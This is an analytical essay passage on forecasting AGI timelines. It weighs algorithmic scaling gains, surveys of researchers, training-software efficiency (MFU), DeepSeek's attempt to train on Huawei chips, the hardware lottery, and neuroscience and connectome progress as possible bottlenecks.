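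Much of the rest appeared when they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. For both, the error in predicting text followed the same kind of curve:

L − L₀ = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the error, L₀ is the part that no model can remove, C is training compute and A is a constant. The exponent α, which sets how quickly the error falls as compute grows, was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The ratio was about 8x in the smallest comparison, 29x at a lower error, and about 77x when the MIT researchers extrapolated to 2017 budgets.

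One other gain that depends on scale came from changing how compute is divided between the size of a network and the amount of text it is trained on. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger network. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that network size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small models but a lot in large ones.

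The MIT researchers estimate that, at 2023 compute budgets, replacing LSTMs with early Transformers improved training efficiency 352x, the Chinchilla correction 3.7x and everything else 2.6x, for a combined gain of about 3,360x. The gains from the first two changes depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms.

The total is uncertain. The largest networks in the experiment had 29 million parameters, so estimating the total at 2023 compute budgets meant extrapolating by a factor of roughly 100,000. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485x or as high as 35,860x, and another version of this check gives an even wider range. People have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap with Transformers. But the two scale-dependent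 changes contributed most of the progress under every variation the researchers tried.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how long one missing idea could delay progress. If nobody had invented the Transformer and the compute for LSTMs had grown 5x per year, LSTMs would have needed about 3.6 years to make up a factor of 352. The delay would also have grown, because LSTMs would need about 1.4 years to match each additional year of Transformer progress. Someone would probably have found a substitute before long, since several other designs now perform about as well as the Transformer. Still, a delay of several years is much longer than the delay from a poor compiler.

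The Transformer would have been much less useful without the chips to train it at scale. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. The division reasonably describes what researchers were working on, but much of the measured benefit of the Transformer, introduced in 2017, came during the age of scaling, when companies trained it with far more compute.

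The choice of baseline creates a problem for forecasts. The MIT researchers consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. Algorithmic efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to ordinary Transformers. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster starting from today's models needs to know how much future algorithms will improve on today's. In the extreme case of no improvement, effective compute grows 5x a year instead of 15x, and a 1,000-fold gain takes 4.3 years instead of 2.6.

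### Whether small experiments are enough

A laboratory limited to 10^16 FLOP per model may have seen algorithms improve only about 20x over the decade. Moore's law, the rule that chips double in density about every two years, would have given it 32x, so better chips mattered more to it than better algorithms. The largest companies gained thousands of times from the same algorithmic advances.

This is a problem for Byrnes's view that progress toward AGI depends on researchers with toy models. An excellent idea may look only slightly useful at toy scale, and others might even make small models worse. Small experiments have misled good researchers before. Later studies traced the error in the recommendation that Chinchilla corrected partly to the small size of the models it was based on.

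However, the MIT experiments also provide some of the best evidence for Byrnes's view. The Transformer was already about eight times more efficient in tiny models, so researchers could see that it was promising without a huge cluster. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, less than a millionth of Grok 4's training compute, and that was enough to show that the two designs scale differently. Researchers may learn much more by measuring how quickly an idea improves with size than by testing it at a single size.

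The MIT researchers already knew which design had won. Someone searching for a new one might have to test a thousand. Testing each design at one set of sizes takes about 12 hours on eight V100s, so the whole search would take 500 days, or five days on 800 V100s. A chip shortage would slow this search a great deal for a university but hardly at all for a large company.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats scale-dependent gains as moderate evidence that restricting algorithmic research would achieve little if compute kept growing. That seems right for methods like the Transformer, which become more valuable as training runs grow, even if researchers discover nothing new. It would be much less true if AGI required an idea nobody has had yet. Forethought considers the same gains only weak evidence against extrapolating past algorithmic progress.

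This history is also biased. Chips kept getting cheaper, so researchers had good reason to keep the methods that used them well and abandon the rest. The methods they kept depend on compute, but that doesn't show that every route to AGI does. Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to be an exception, and no past example settles whether he is right.

### What researchers say when asked

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Between June and August 2022, 738 of them replied, though each saw only some of the questions. To learn how much past progress depended on each input, AI Impacts described a past with less of that input and asked, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?"

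| What respondents had to imagine | Median answer |
|---|---|
| "only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI research" | 25% less |
| Hardware costs "had fallen by only a factor of 5" instead of 20 | 60% less |
| "half as much effort put into increasing the size and availability of training datasets" | 50% less |
| "AI research had half as much funding" | 35% less |
| "half as much progress in AI algorithms" | 50% less |

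Cheap hardware comes first and the number of researchers last, but this may not mean that compute sets the pace, because the questions describe cuts of different sizes. If hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, chips end up four times as expensive, so the same money buys a quarter as many. Half the funding still buys half as many. The hardware question therefore described a bigger loss of compute than the funding question, which alone could explain why it got the bigger answer.

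The percentages are also hard to reconcile with measurements. Over about a decade, training compute for language models grew by seven powers of ten, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms added more than four. Losing three quarters of the compute removes 0.6 of a power of ten, or about 5% of the combined gain. Even if algorithmic progress had shrunk by the same amount, the total loss would be closer to 10% than 60%. Respondents may have been thinking of achievements instead, such as the first model to write a decent essay. Having only a quarter of the compute can delay several of those past the end of a decade.

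The medians are also inconsistent if each input contributes separately. If halving algorithmic progress would have halved all progress, then algorithms were responsible for all of it, which leaves nothing for hardware. Both answers can be right only if the inputs depend on each other, for example if cheaper chips help researchers find better algorithms. People who think compute determines when AGI arrives believe roughly this, but it may be reading too much into quick answers from busy people.

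*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 survey and a larger one from October 2023, with 2,778 respondents. The paper also reports that researchers rated the falling cost of computing as the most important of the five inputs. But far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question. Wording greatly affected other answers. In 2023, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

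A 2023 survey by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, seems to suggest the opposite. It asked more than 400 AI researchers about their own work, and more of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success. Talent also limited their choice of projects more often, and more of them would have spent extra money on talent than on compute. They rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute.

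The results are compatible, because a shortage can limit the whole field without being what most researchers notice in their own work. Researchers tend to choose projects that suit the computers they have, so someone with eight chips is unlikely to report abandoning a project because it needed 80,000. Hiring one more good person can also make a big difference to a project, even if the field would have lost only a quarter of its progress with half as many people.

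In CSET's survey, the researchers who used the most compute worried most about not having enough. Their answers matter more than the average if the companies training the largest models are the ones most likely to build AGI. But if the missing algorithm is more likely to come from someone working with toy models, the average answer may matter more, and the main concern would be a shortage of talent.

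## How much time compilers and other software tools could cost

Poor software wastes part of every chip's time, which has the same effect as owning fewer chips. The waste is fairly easy to measure and amounts to months of delay. If the software doesn't exist at all, a developer may be unable to use a chip, or a researcher may never try an idea, and those delays could last for years.

### From a model's code to the chip

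Researchers usually describe a model in Python using a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which supplies ready-made building blocks. Chips can't run Python, so a compiler translates the description into instructions they can execute. For common operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, the framework uses kernels, which are fast programs that engineers have already written. Other libraries move data between chips when thousands of them train one model. Together these layers make up the software stack, which on Nvidia chips is built on CUDA.

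Automatic code translation can be very wasteful. In an Effective Altruism Forum post about the limits of AI hardware, written soon after GPT-4 came out, Brian compared it to powering a giant flashlight from a nuclear plant and pointing it at solar panels. He thought even a junior engineer's kernel would be far faster than automatically generated code, and a senior engineer's would be only slightly faster than the junior's.

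A lot of the waste comes from moving data. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory next to the units that do arithmetic. When a program runs two operations separately, it writes the result of the first to main memory and reads it back for the second. A "fused" kernel does both while the numbers are still in the fast memory.

FlashAttention does this for attention, the operation in which a Transformer compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the others. Suppose a model makes 32 sets of comparisons in each layer and reads 8,192 tokens. Each set produces 8,192 × 8,192 scores, or about 67 million. At two bytes per score, all 32 sets take up 4.3 GB. A simple program writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to turn them into weights that add up to 1, writes the weights, and reads those back to combine the tokens. That moves about 17 GB per layer, which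 takes an H100 about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take about 1 millisecond at full speed.

FlashAttention processes the tokens in blocks. It keeps track of the largest score so far and a running total of the weights, and corrects its earlier results whenever it finds a larger score. Apart from rounding, this gives the same answer as using the whole table of scores, without having to store the table. The inputs and final result take up less than 0.3 GB.

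### How much of a chip's speed training runs use

The standard measure of waste is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / peak FLOP per second

Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then about four more operations to work out the corrections. It recommends aiming for a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) above 40%, which means these operations use more than 40% of the hardware's peak computing speed.

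Many large runs fall well short of that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for one, in which the AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. When training ran smoothly, MFU was 21%, or about 3,400 tokens per second on each chip. The run was interrupted 103 times and typically needed another 34 minutes after each interruption to get back to 90% of its normal speed, which reduced the average MFU to 18%. Only 77% of the 22 days went into work that ended up in the final model, and that work was about 14% (18% × 77%) of what the chips could have done in that time.

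Nvidia's own researchers don't do much better. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) found an average MFU of 25% across 608 training jobs at one research group, and under 14% for the largest job, which used 5,888 chips. Pedersen and colleagues consider 35–50% healthy. xAI was getting about 11% from its roughly 500,000 GPUs, according to an internal memo described in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. A researcher at a rival company said most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%.

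Lambda's *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques* reports that most large runs reach 35–45% MFU and describes tests on Llama models that exceeded 60%. Lambda rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in making its results look good, but 60% is a reasonable guess at the practical ceiling. The table shows how much sooner AGI would arrive if every developer went from a given MFU to that ceiling. It uses the one-off-loss formula from earlier and assumes effective compute grows 15x a year.

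| MFU today | Example | Time saved by reaching 60% | Time saved by reaching 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | xAI | 7.5 months | 9.8 months |
| 21% | Beam, running smoothly | 4.7 months | 6.9 months |
| 25% | Average of the 608 Nvidia jobs | 3.9 months | 6.1 months |
| 40% | A typical large run, by Lambda's estimate | 1.8 months | 4.1 months |

If the same waste also affects experiments, and algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute grows, the delay at Beam's MFU rises from 4.7 months to about 8 months.

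MFU figures can be badly wrong. One of Nvidia's jobs was reported at 54%, but the software was counting operations the model never performed, and the corrected figure was 18%. Beam can also be compared with the fastest training speed reported on the same type of chip, which avoids relying on the 60% ceiling. Nvidia says it trained DeepSeek-V3, another large language model, at 1,648 trillion operations per second on each GB300, about 3.5 times Beam's speed. Closing that gap would save about five and a half months. Nvidia's test used only 256 chips and a different model, so the quality of Reflection's software may not explain the whole gap.

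Better compilers could recover only some of this time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that exchanging data between chips takes 10–15% of their time, even with only 64 chips. Chips that work on different layers of a model can spend another 15–25% of their time waiting for each other. Interruptions are a separate problem. Near the end of the Beam run, Reflection relaunched it with several fixes, including better detection of faulty hardware, and the share of useful time rose from 73% to 92%. If every developer had the same problem, fixing it would save about a month.

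Some of the waste is human error. A robotics team at Nvidia left a debugging option on, which made 256 chips check every exchange of data over a slow connection. Training ran 2.5 times faster once they turned it off. No compiler would have helped, and the team noticed the problem only because Pedersen and colleagues had given them a new way to measure utilization.

### Smaller numbers

All these percentages compare a run's speed with the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers. Chips can calculate faster with less precise numbers, so a run using 4-bit numbers could score above 100%, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues, large matrix multiplications ran about 3.4 times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. If whole training runs sped up that much without making the model worse, the gain would be worth about another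 five months.

This gain can disappear in practice. Pedersen and colleagues also followed a training run on 6,144 chips that normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Engineers switched it to 16-bit numbers several times while looking for faults, and its speed hardly changed, so arithmetic probably didn't limit that run.

Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) is more optimistic. It summarizes an argument by Dan Fu, who leads the company's kernel research, that designing software and chips together will bring the next tenfold gain. He points to a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of about 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, and to single-digit percentages for running finished models. Together AI earns money from making models run faster, so it has a financial interest in this estimate. Even if Fu is right, a tenfold gain would bring AGI forward by only about ten months.

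### Proebsting's law

In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting observed that better compilers double the speed of typical programs only every 18 years, a gain of about 4% a year.

Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, measured how much compiler optimization speeds up programs on a single workstation. He ran standard programs with the compiler's optimizations switched off and compared the results with the best speeds the manufacturer had reported. Optimization made ordinary programs 3.3 times faster on average and scientific programs 8.1 times faster. Those gains average 2.8% and 4.9% a year over the 45 years since compiler research began, while hardware was improving by about 60% a year. The true gain was probably somewhat larger, because a modern compiler still makes some improvements with its optimizations off.

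At the current growth rate of effective compute, losing all 45 years of compiler gains would set AI developers back about five months by the figure for ordinary programs and nine months by the figure for scientific ones.

AI software has been improving much faster than Proebsting's law would suggest. Nvidia reports that in six months, better software made Megatron Core, its main training package, 1.5 times faster on the same GB300 chips. Its work on two other frameworks made TorchTitan about 6 times faster and JAX nearly 10 times faster. Gains can be even larger when running finished models. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* lists a benchmark in which an AMD chip's text output from a DeepSeek model rose 110-fold in 26 days.

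These figures mostly reflect how bad the software was at the start. JAX reached 1,025 trillion operations per second after a tenfold gain, so six months earlier it ran at only about 100 trillion, or less than 5% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Another tenfold gain would take it to more than four times that peak. A leading laboratory would also have started with better software, such as Megatron Core.

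Brian argued that engineers had already used up the easy gains from CUDA kernels. The 2026 results suggest that each new chip brings more easy gains. They don't show that a mature software stack keeps improving this fast, and Proebsting's law may describe such a stack fairly well.

### Could the delay fall from months to weeks?

The estimates above support Byrnes's guess of a few months, though much of that time depends on things other than compilers. He gave no reason why the delay should fall to a few weeks in a decade's time.

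Perhaps he meant that engineers will keep improving the tools while researchers look for the algorithm, so little waste will be left when the researchers find it. This assumes that the search takes about a decade, that the new algorithm runs well on tools built for today's models, and that engineers improve the tools faster than new chips make them obsolete.

Assuming a ceiling of 60%, Beam's MFU would have to rise from 21% to about 51% to cut the delay from the remaining waste to three weeks. At Proebsting's pace, it would reach 31% in ten years, which leaves a delay of almost three months. At the pace Nvidia reports for Megatron Core, it would reach 51% in about 13 months. But Nvidia will probably have replaced the GB300 by then, and the new chip will need new kernels. Four years after Byrnes wrote, large training runs still use well under half of their chips' speed.

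The other possibility is that the waste stays but effective compute grows faster. If the stack still wasted half the compute, effective compute would have to grow by the 160,000-fold a year mentioned earlier. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research might accept such growth, but Byrnes was not relying on it.

A bit of both would be enough. If large runs typically reach 40% MFU and effective compute grows 250x a year, the fastest growth considered earlier, raising MFU to 60% would save a little under four weeks. Growth that fast is unlikely, so Byrnes's claim holds up best if the software for new chips starts to mature within weeks of their release.

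Compilers matter little in Byrnes's theory. If AGI can run and train on one gaming GPU, a lab with a bad compiler can use three GPUs instead. Better tools would save time only by letting researchers test more ideas in a day.

### Optimization by AI

AI systems could make the tools mature sooner, because they can now write and improve kernels. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses language models to write many versions of a program, tests them and builds on the best. It made an important matrix-multiplication kernel for Google's Gemini models 23% faster and sped up a FlashAttention kernel by as much as 32.5%.

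The faster matrix-multiplication kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of that time. By the one-off-loss formula, a 1% saving brings AGI forward by a little over a day. Google would need many such improvements to gain a month, although an automated system can keep looking for them.

Anthropic reports larger speed-ups. It tests how much its models can speed up a program that trains a small language model, and the average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. If laboratories could train their largest models 52 times faster, AGI would arrive nearly a year and a half sooner.

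Training runs at leading laboratories can't be sped up 52-fold in this way, because they don't have that much waste to remove. At 21% model FLOP utilization (MFU), a 52-fold speed-up would mean running the chips at almost 11 times their 16-bit peak. The program that Anthropic's models sped up 52-fold must have started at less than 2% of the speed its hardware could reach, unless the models also reduced the amount of arithmetic. Engineers at leading laboratories have already made most of the improvements that such a program lacks.

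Large runs also lose time in ways that a small one doesn't. If half of a large run's time went to arithmetic and half to moving data between chips and recovering from faults, making the arithmetic 52 times faster would not quite double the run's speed. The test is better evidence that AI models have become good at programming than that they can speed up frontier training. Even so, Together AI reports that people already use AI models to help write fast GPU kernels. This could matter most for unusual kernels that nobody would otherwise have time to write.

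### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

A developer can make up for a slow software stack by waiting longer or using more chips, but if the stack doesn't work, a training run may never finish, even on a large number of chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek seems to have had this second problem with Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025.

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to replace its Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on the Ascend chips but couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for running the finished model. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues*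 (2025) reports that these problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned launch in May. DeepSeek had lost about three months by the time the story came out in mid-August. The Financial Times relied on three unnamed people, so the details are uncertain.

Software was probably only part of the trouble. Ritwik Gupta of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that people considered Huawei's software inferior to Nvidia's. But SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that other critics blamed unstable chips and slow connections between them. Good software can make up for some instability. The Beam run continued through 103 interruptions because its software typically restarted it within ten minutes.

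Huawei's stack has since improved. In June 2026, the Shenzhen government said a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines an existing model, so this doesn't show that the chips could have trained one from scratch. Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training at the time, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

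In September, DeepSeek released versions of its own kernels and compiler tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) say DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascends. It reportedly aims to do so in 2027 on the Ascend 950 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

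If the plan works, DeepSeek will train a full model on Huawei chips about two years after it first tried. Some of that time went into hardware, since the Ascend 950 is a newer chip, so two years is a rough upper estimate of how long two capable companies need to make an unusable software stack usable.

DeepSeek lost only months because it could go back to Nvidia chips, and developers elsewhere lost no time. A missing software stack would delay AGI by two years only if no leading developer had a working alternative and work on the new stack began after everything else was ready. A war over Taiwan could force many developers onto unfamiliar chips at once, but they could adapt their software while new chip factories were being built, since building the factories would take longer.

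### Ideas that don't fit the tools

The longest delays could come from tools that keep researchers from finding the right algorithm. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. One of her examples is the long neglect of neural networks before 2012. If AGI needs an idea that runs badly on today's chips, researchers may already have dropped it.

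Each core of an H100 chip has special units for multiplying matrices, and Pedersen and colleagues calculate that these do 16 times as many operations per cycle as its general-purpose units. A method that can't use matrix multiplication therefore starts out about 16 times slower. Researchers who recognized its value anyway would make up for this handicap in about a year at current growth rates, but if they rejected it for being slow, the delay would last until somebody tried it again.

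A missing kernel can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Researchers concentrate on operations that already have fast kernels, which gives engineers more reason to improve those same kernels. Brian calls this the "Kernel Curse". Kernel support influenced the design of Reflection's Beam, for example. Earlier versions used attention heads of size 256, but FlashAttention-4 had a fault at that size on the new chips. Reflection switched to 128, which more kernels supported, partly so that experiments could resume sooner, and found no loss of quality.

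A head size is easy to change and test, but an entirely different way of learning might need several new kernels before anyone could train a useful-sized model with it, and few people would write them for an idea with no results. AI systems that write kernels could greatly reduce this obstacle, but they can't change the chips, and a new chip takes years to design.

If toy models are enough to find the algorithm, as Byrnes believes, the hardware lottery should matter less. PyTorch and JAX can run almost any calculation, if sometimes slowly, and some scientists already use JAX for work unrelated to deep learning. A model that normally trains in a minute is still easy to study if it takes 16 minutes. A 16-fold slowdown is a bigger problem for ideas that look good only at large scale, because it can make the decisive experiment too expensive.

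Nobody knows how many good ideas researchers have lost this way, because an idea that still lacks the right tools looks much the same as one that doesn't work. The best-known examples, including neural networks, are ideas that eventually succeeded.

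## Whether AGI must wait for neuroscience

Neuroscience could delay AGI by most of a century or not at all, depending on how much of the brain developers have to understand or copy. If larger and better-trained language models become AGI, developers need no new facts about the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

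Language models might instead fall short because the brain learns in some way that they don't. AGI would then wait until someone found that way of learning, either by studying brains or by experimenting with computers. If nobody found it, developers could still try whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and copying it into a computer cell by cell.

### The cortex and the genome

Byrnes's main evidence for an undiscovered way of learning is the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that handles vision, language and planning. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Because the units look so alike, he thinks the whole cortex runs one learning algorithm, which starts out more or less random and learns from its inputs.

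Some well-known experiments support this. Neuroscientists at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could see with them. In people who have been blind since early childhood, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. But the cortex is only roughly uniform. The layer that receives most of the input is thick in visual areas and almost absent in the area that controls movement. Such differences could be minor adjustments to one algorithm, or they could mean that the cortex uses several.

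The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes. The forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that describing every connection in one human brain would take about 2 petabytes, nearly three million times as much, though its author relied heavily on the AI model Claude for the estimates. Genes therefore can't list the connections. They can only supply rules for growing a brain and for changing it with experience, and Byrnes takes this as evidence that the rules are fairly simple.

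The neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew a different conclusion from the same fact in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). A colt can walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how from experience. Zador thinks evolution produced compact rules that wire up useful circuits in advance, and that these rules explain most of what animals can do. If people depend on them too, AI researchers may need to discover many such rules as well as a learning algorithm, and 750 megabytes could hold a lot of them.

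Byrnes argues convincingly that innate wiring, which may explain how a colt walks, can't explain much of the abilities that matter most to AGI, such as learning physics. People with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, and evolution couldn't have prepared them for any of these.

He also points to the dozens of conflicting theories about what each layer of the cortex does. A complete and correct theory would let programmers build something that could see, talk and do science, but theorists have built only toy programs. This is convincing evidence that nobody has a complete theory, but weaker evidence that the answer is far from anything people have tried. Neural networks could do little more than read digits in 1989, and one of today's theories could likewise be mostly right and still look useless at a small scale.

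### Learning algorithms and innate drives

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, about 96% by volume, includes the cortex and learns nearly everything from scratch. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger, fear of pain and the wish to be liked. These drives supply the rewards that train the larger part. AlphaZero is similarly divided into a learning algorithm and a rule that rewards winning.

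Because of this division, Byrnes thinks only some neuroscience would speed up AGI. Someone who discovered how the cortex learns could build a very capable machine and give it any simple drive, such as making money. Discovering how the hypothalamus produces compassion wouldn't enable anyone to build AGI, but it could help others build one that cares about human beings. He would therefore like neuroscientists to understand the drives before the cortex.

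Adam Marblestone, who runs the nonprofit Convergent Research, has a theory that makes this line harder to draw. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain trains itself as a neural network does, by reducing error, but that it uses many measures of error, which differ between brain areas and change as a child grows. For example, a baby might have a built-in preference for looking at faces, which helps it learn who people are and later what they are saying. A language model gets most of its training from a single measure, how well it predicts the next word.

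If Marblestone is right, people may learn from so little experience partly because evolution gave them a good set of lessons. Innate drives would then matter for ability as well as for motives, and research on the hypothalamus would also speed up AGI. Byrnes accepts this for a few drives, such as curiosity. Researchers could test the two theories against each other by training the same algorithm twice, once with a simple reward and once with a rich set of brain-like rewards, but nobody has done this with a system that has anything like human abilities.

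Zador and more than 20 colleagues, including LeCun, went further in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), calling for a large research program at the border of neuroscience and AI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal would pass by behaving like the real one. An artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam. They argued that the skills animals share took hundreds of millions of years to evolve and language took very little time, so AI researchers should expect the animal skills to be the hard part.

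They may well be right about which part is harder. But language models learned to write and do mathematics without first learning animal skills such as building a dam, so a machine can do at least some intellectual work without those skills. The program looks more important for robots than for AGI in the sense used here.

### Whether neural networks already resemble the cortex

A common reply to Byrnes is that AI researchers have already found much of what the cortex does. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed that networks trained to recognize objects developed internal activity that predicted the responses of cells in a monkey's visual cortex. Networks that were better at recognizing objects also tended to predict these responses better. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2, an early language model, could account for nearly all the predictable variation in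 some recordings of brain activity in people reading sentences.

The same thing can happen with flies. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to predict how male flies behave while courting. Its training data came from 459 pairs of flies and included no brain recordings, yet activity inside the network had a 35% correlation with activity in real visual neurons.

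These results show that networks and brains often arrive at similar solutions, but not that they learn in the same way. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of more than 200 billion. Children also keep learning after that age, but language models mostly stop when training ends. Byrnes thinks the missing principle would explain differences like these.

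Developers who already have the training text don't necessarily need a model that learns as efficiently as a child. The difference in efficiency matters more for skills with few examples to learn from, such as running a particular company or working in a new branch of science. So the resemblance between neural networks and the cortex makes it more likely that language models are enough for AGI, but doesn't settle the question.

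### How long ideas took to travel from neuroscience to AI

Past discoveries about brains and behavior took roughly 15 to 18 years to become AI methods in the three best-known cases:

| Discovery | AI method | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A simple mathematical model of a neuron (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) | The perceptron, an early network that learns (Rosenblatt, 1958) | 15 years |
| Cells in a cat's visual cortex that detect simple patterns, and others that combine their signals (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) | The neocognitron, a forerunner of convolutional networks (Fukushima, 1980) | 18 years |
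| Animals learn when events differ from what they expect (Rescorla and Wagner, 1972) | Temporal-difference learning, a basic method for learning from rewards (Sutton, 1988) | 16 years |

Practical success often took longer. LeCun's digit reader came 27 years after Hubel and Wiesel's paper, and AlexNet 50 years after. Much of the extra time was spent waiting for faster computers, so a similar discovery today could spread much sooner. These are also only three cases, all famous because they worked, so we can't use them to estimate how many useful findings AI researchers have ignored or how long it takes to make such a finding.

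Rescorla and Wagner were also psychologists who studied behavior, so their work required no knowledge of brain cells. Other important methods drew even less on neuroscience. Backpropagation came from mathematics and engineering, and nobody has shown that the brain uses it. The Transformer came from work on machine translation, and it is hard to name a later major improvement in language models that depended on a new finding about the brain.

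AI researchers sometimes had an idea before neuroscientists found something like it in the brain. In 1992, Long-Ji Lin described a program that learned faster by replaying its past experiences, and two years later neuroscientists reported that rats' brains replay recent experiences during sleep. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like the error signal in Sutton's method, which he had invented without drawing on dopamine research.

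AI researchers could therefore find the missing principle without waiting for neuroscientists, but neuroscience could still shorten the search. Suppose each field independently has a 50% chance of finding the principle within 20 years, with the same chance every year. Together, they would have a 50% chance of finding it within 10 years. Without neuroscience, it would take AI researchers a decade longer to reach the same chance.

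### Maps of worm, fly and mouse brains

Whole brain emulation needs a connectome, a map of every neuron and its connections. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. An emulation also needs recordings of how neurons behave in a living brain, because the map alone doesn't give their firing patterns.

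The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with later work.

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 300 | Complete, from about ten animals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections continuing | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for both sexes | Much of the brain, but mostly not cell by cell |
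| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% of the brain | Small samples from patients |

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, took about 15 years. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In September 2026, the Janelia research campus, Google and their partners published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*). It covers 166,000 neurons, and the team plans to map two small fish next, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

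Researchers have scanned one cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had corrected the tracings of only about 1,700 of the long fibers that carry signals between those neurons. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimeters, or 2–3% of a mouse brain. One of them seems to have lost American government funding in 2025 but continued its technical work.

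### What the simulations can do

Forty years after the first worm connectome, nobody has a program that does everything a worm does. The best attempt, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in detail, along with 96 muscles and the surrounding fluid. The virtual worm can wriggle toward food in a realistic zigzag. But its makers adjusted the strengths of its connections until the activity looked right, and those strengths never change, so the worm can't learn.

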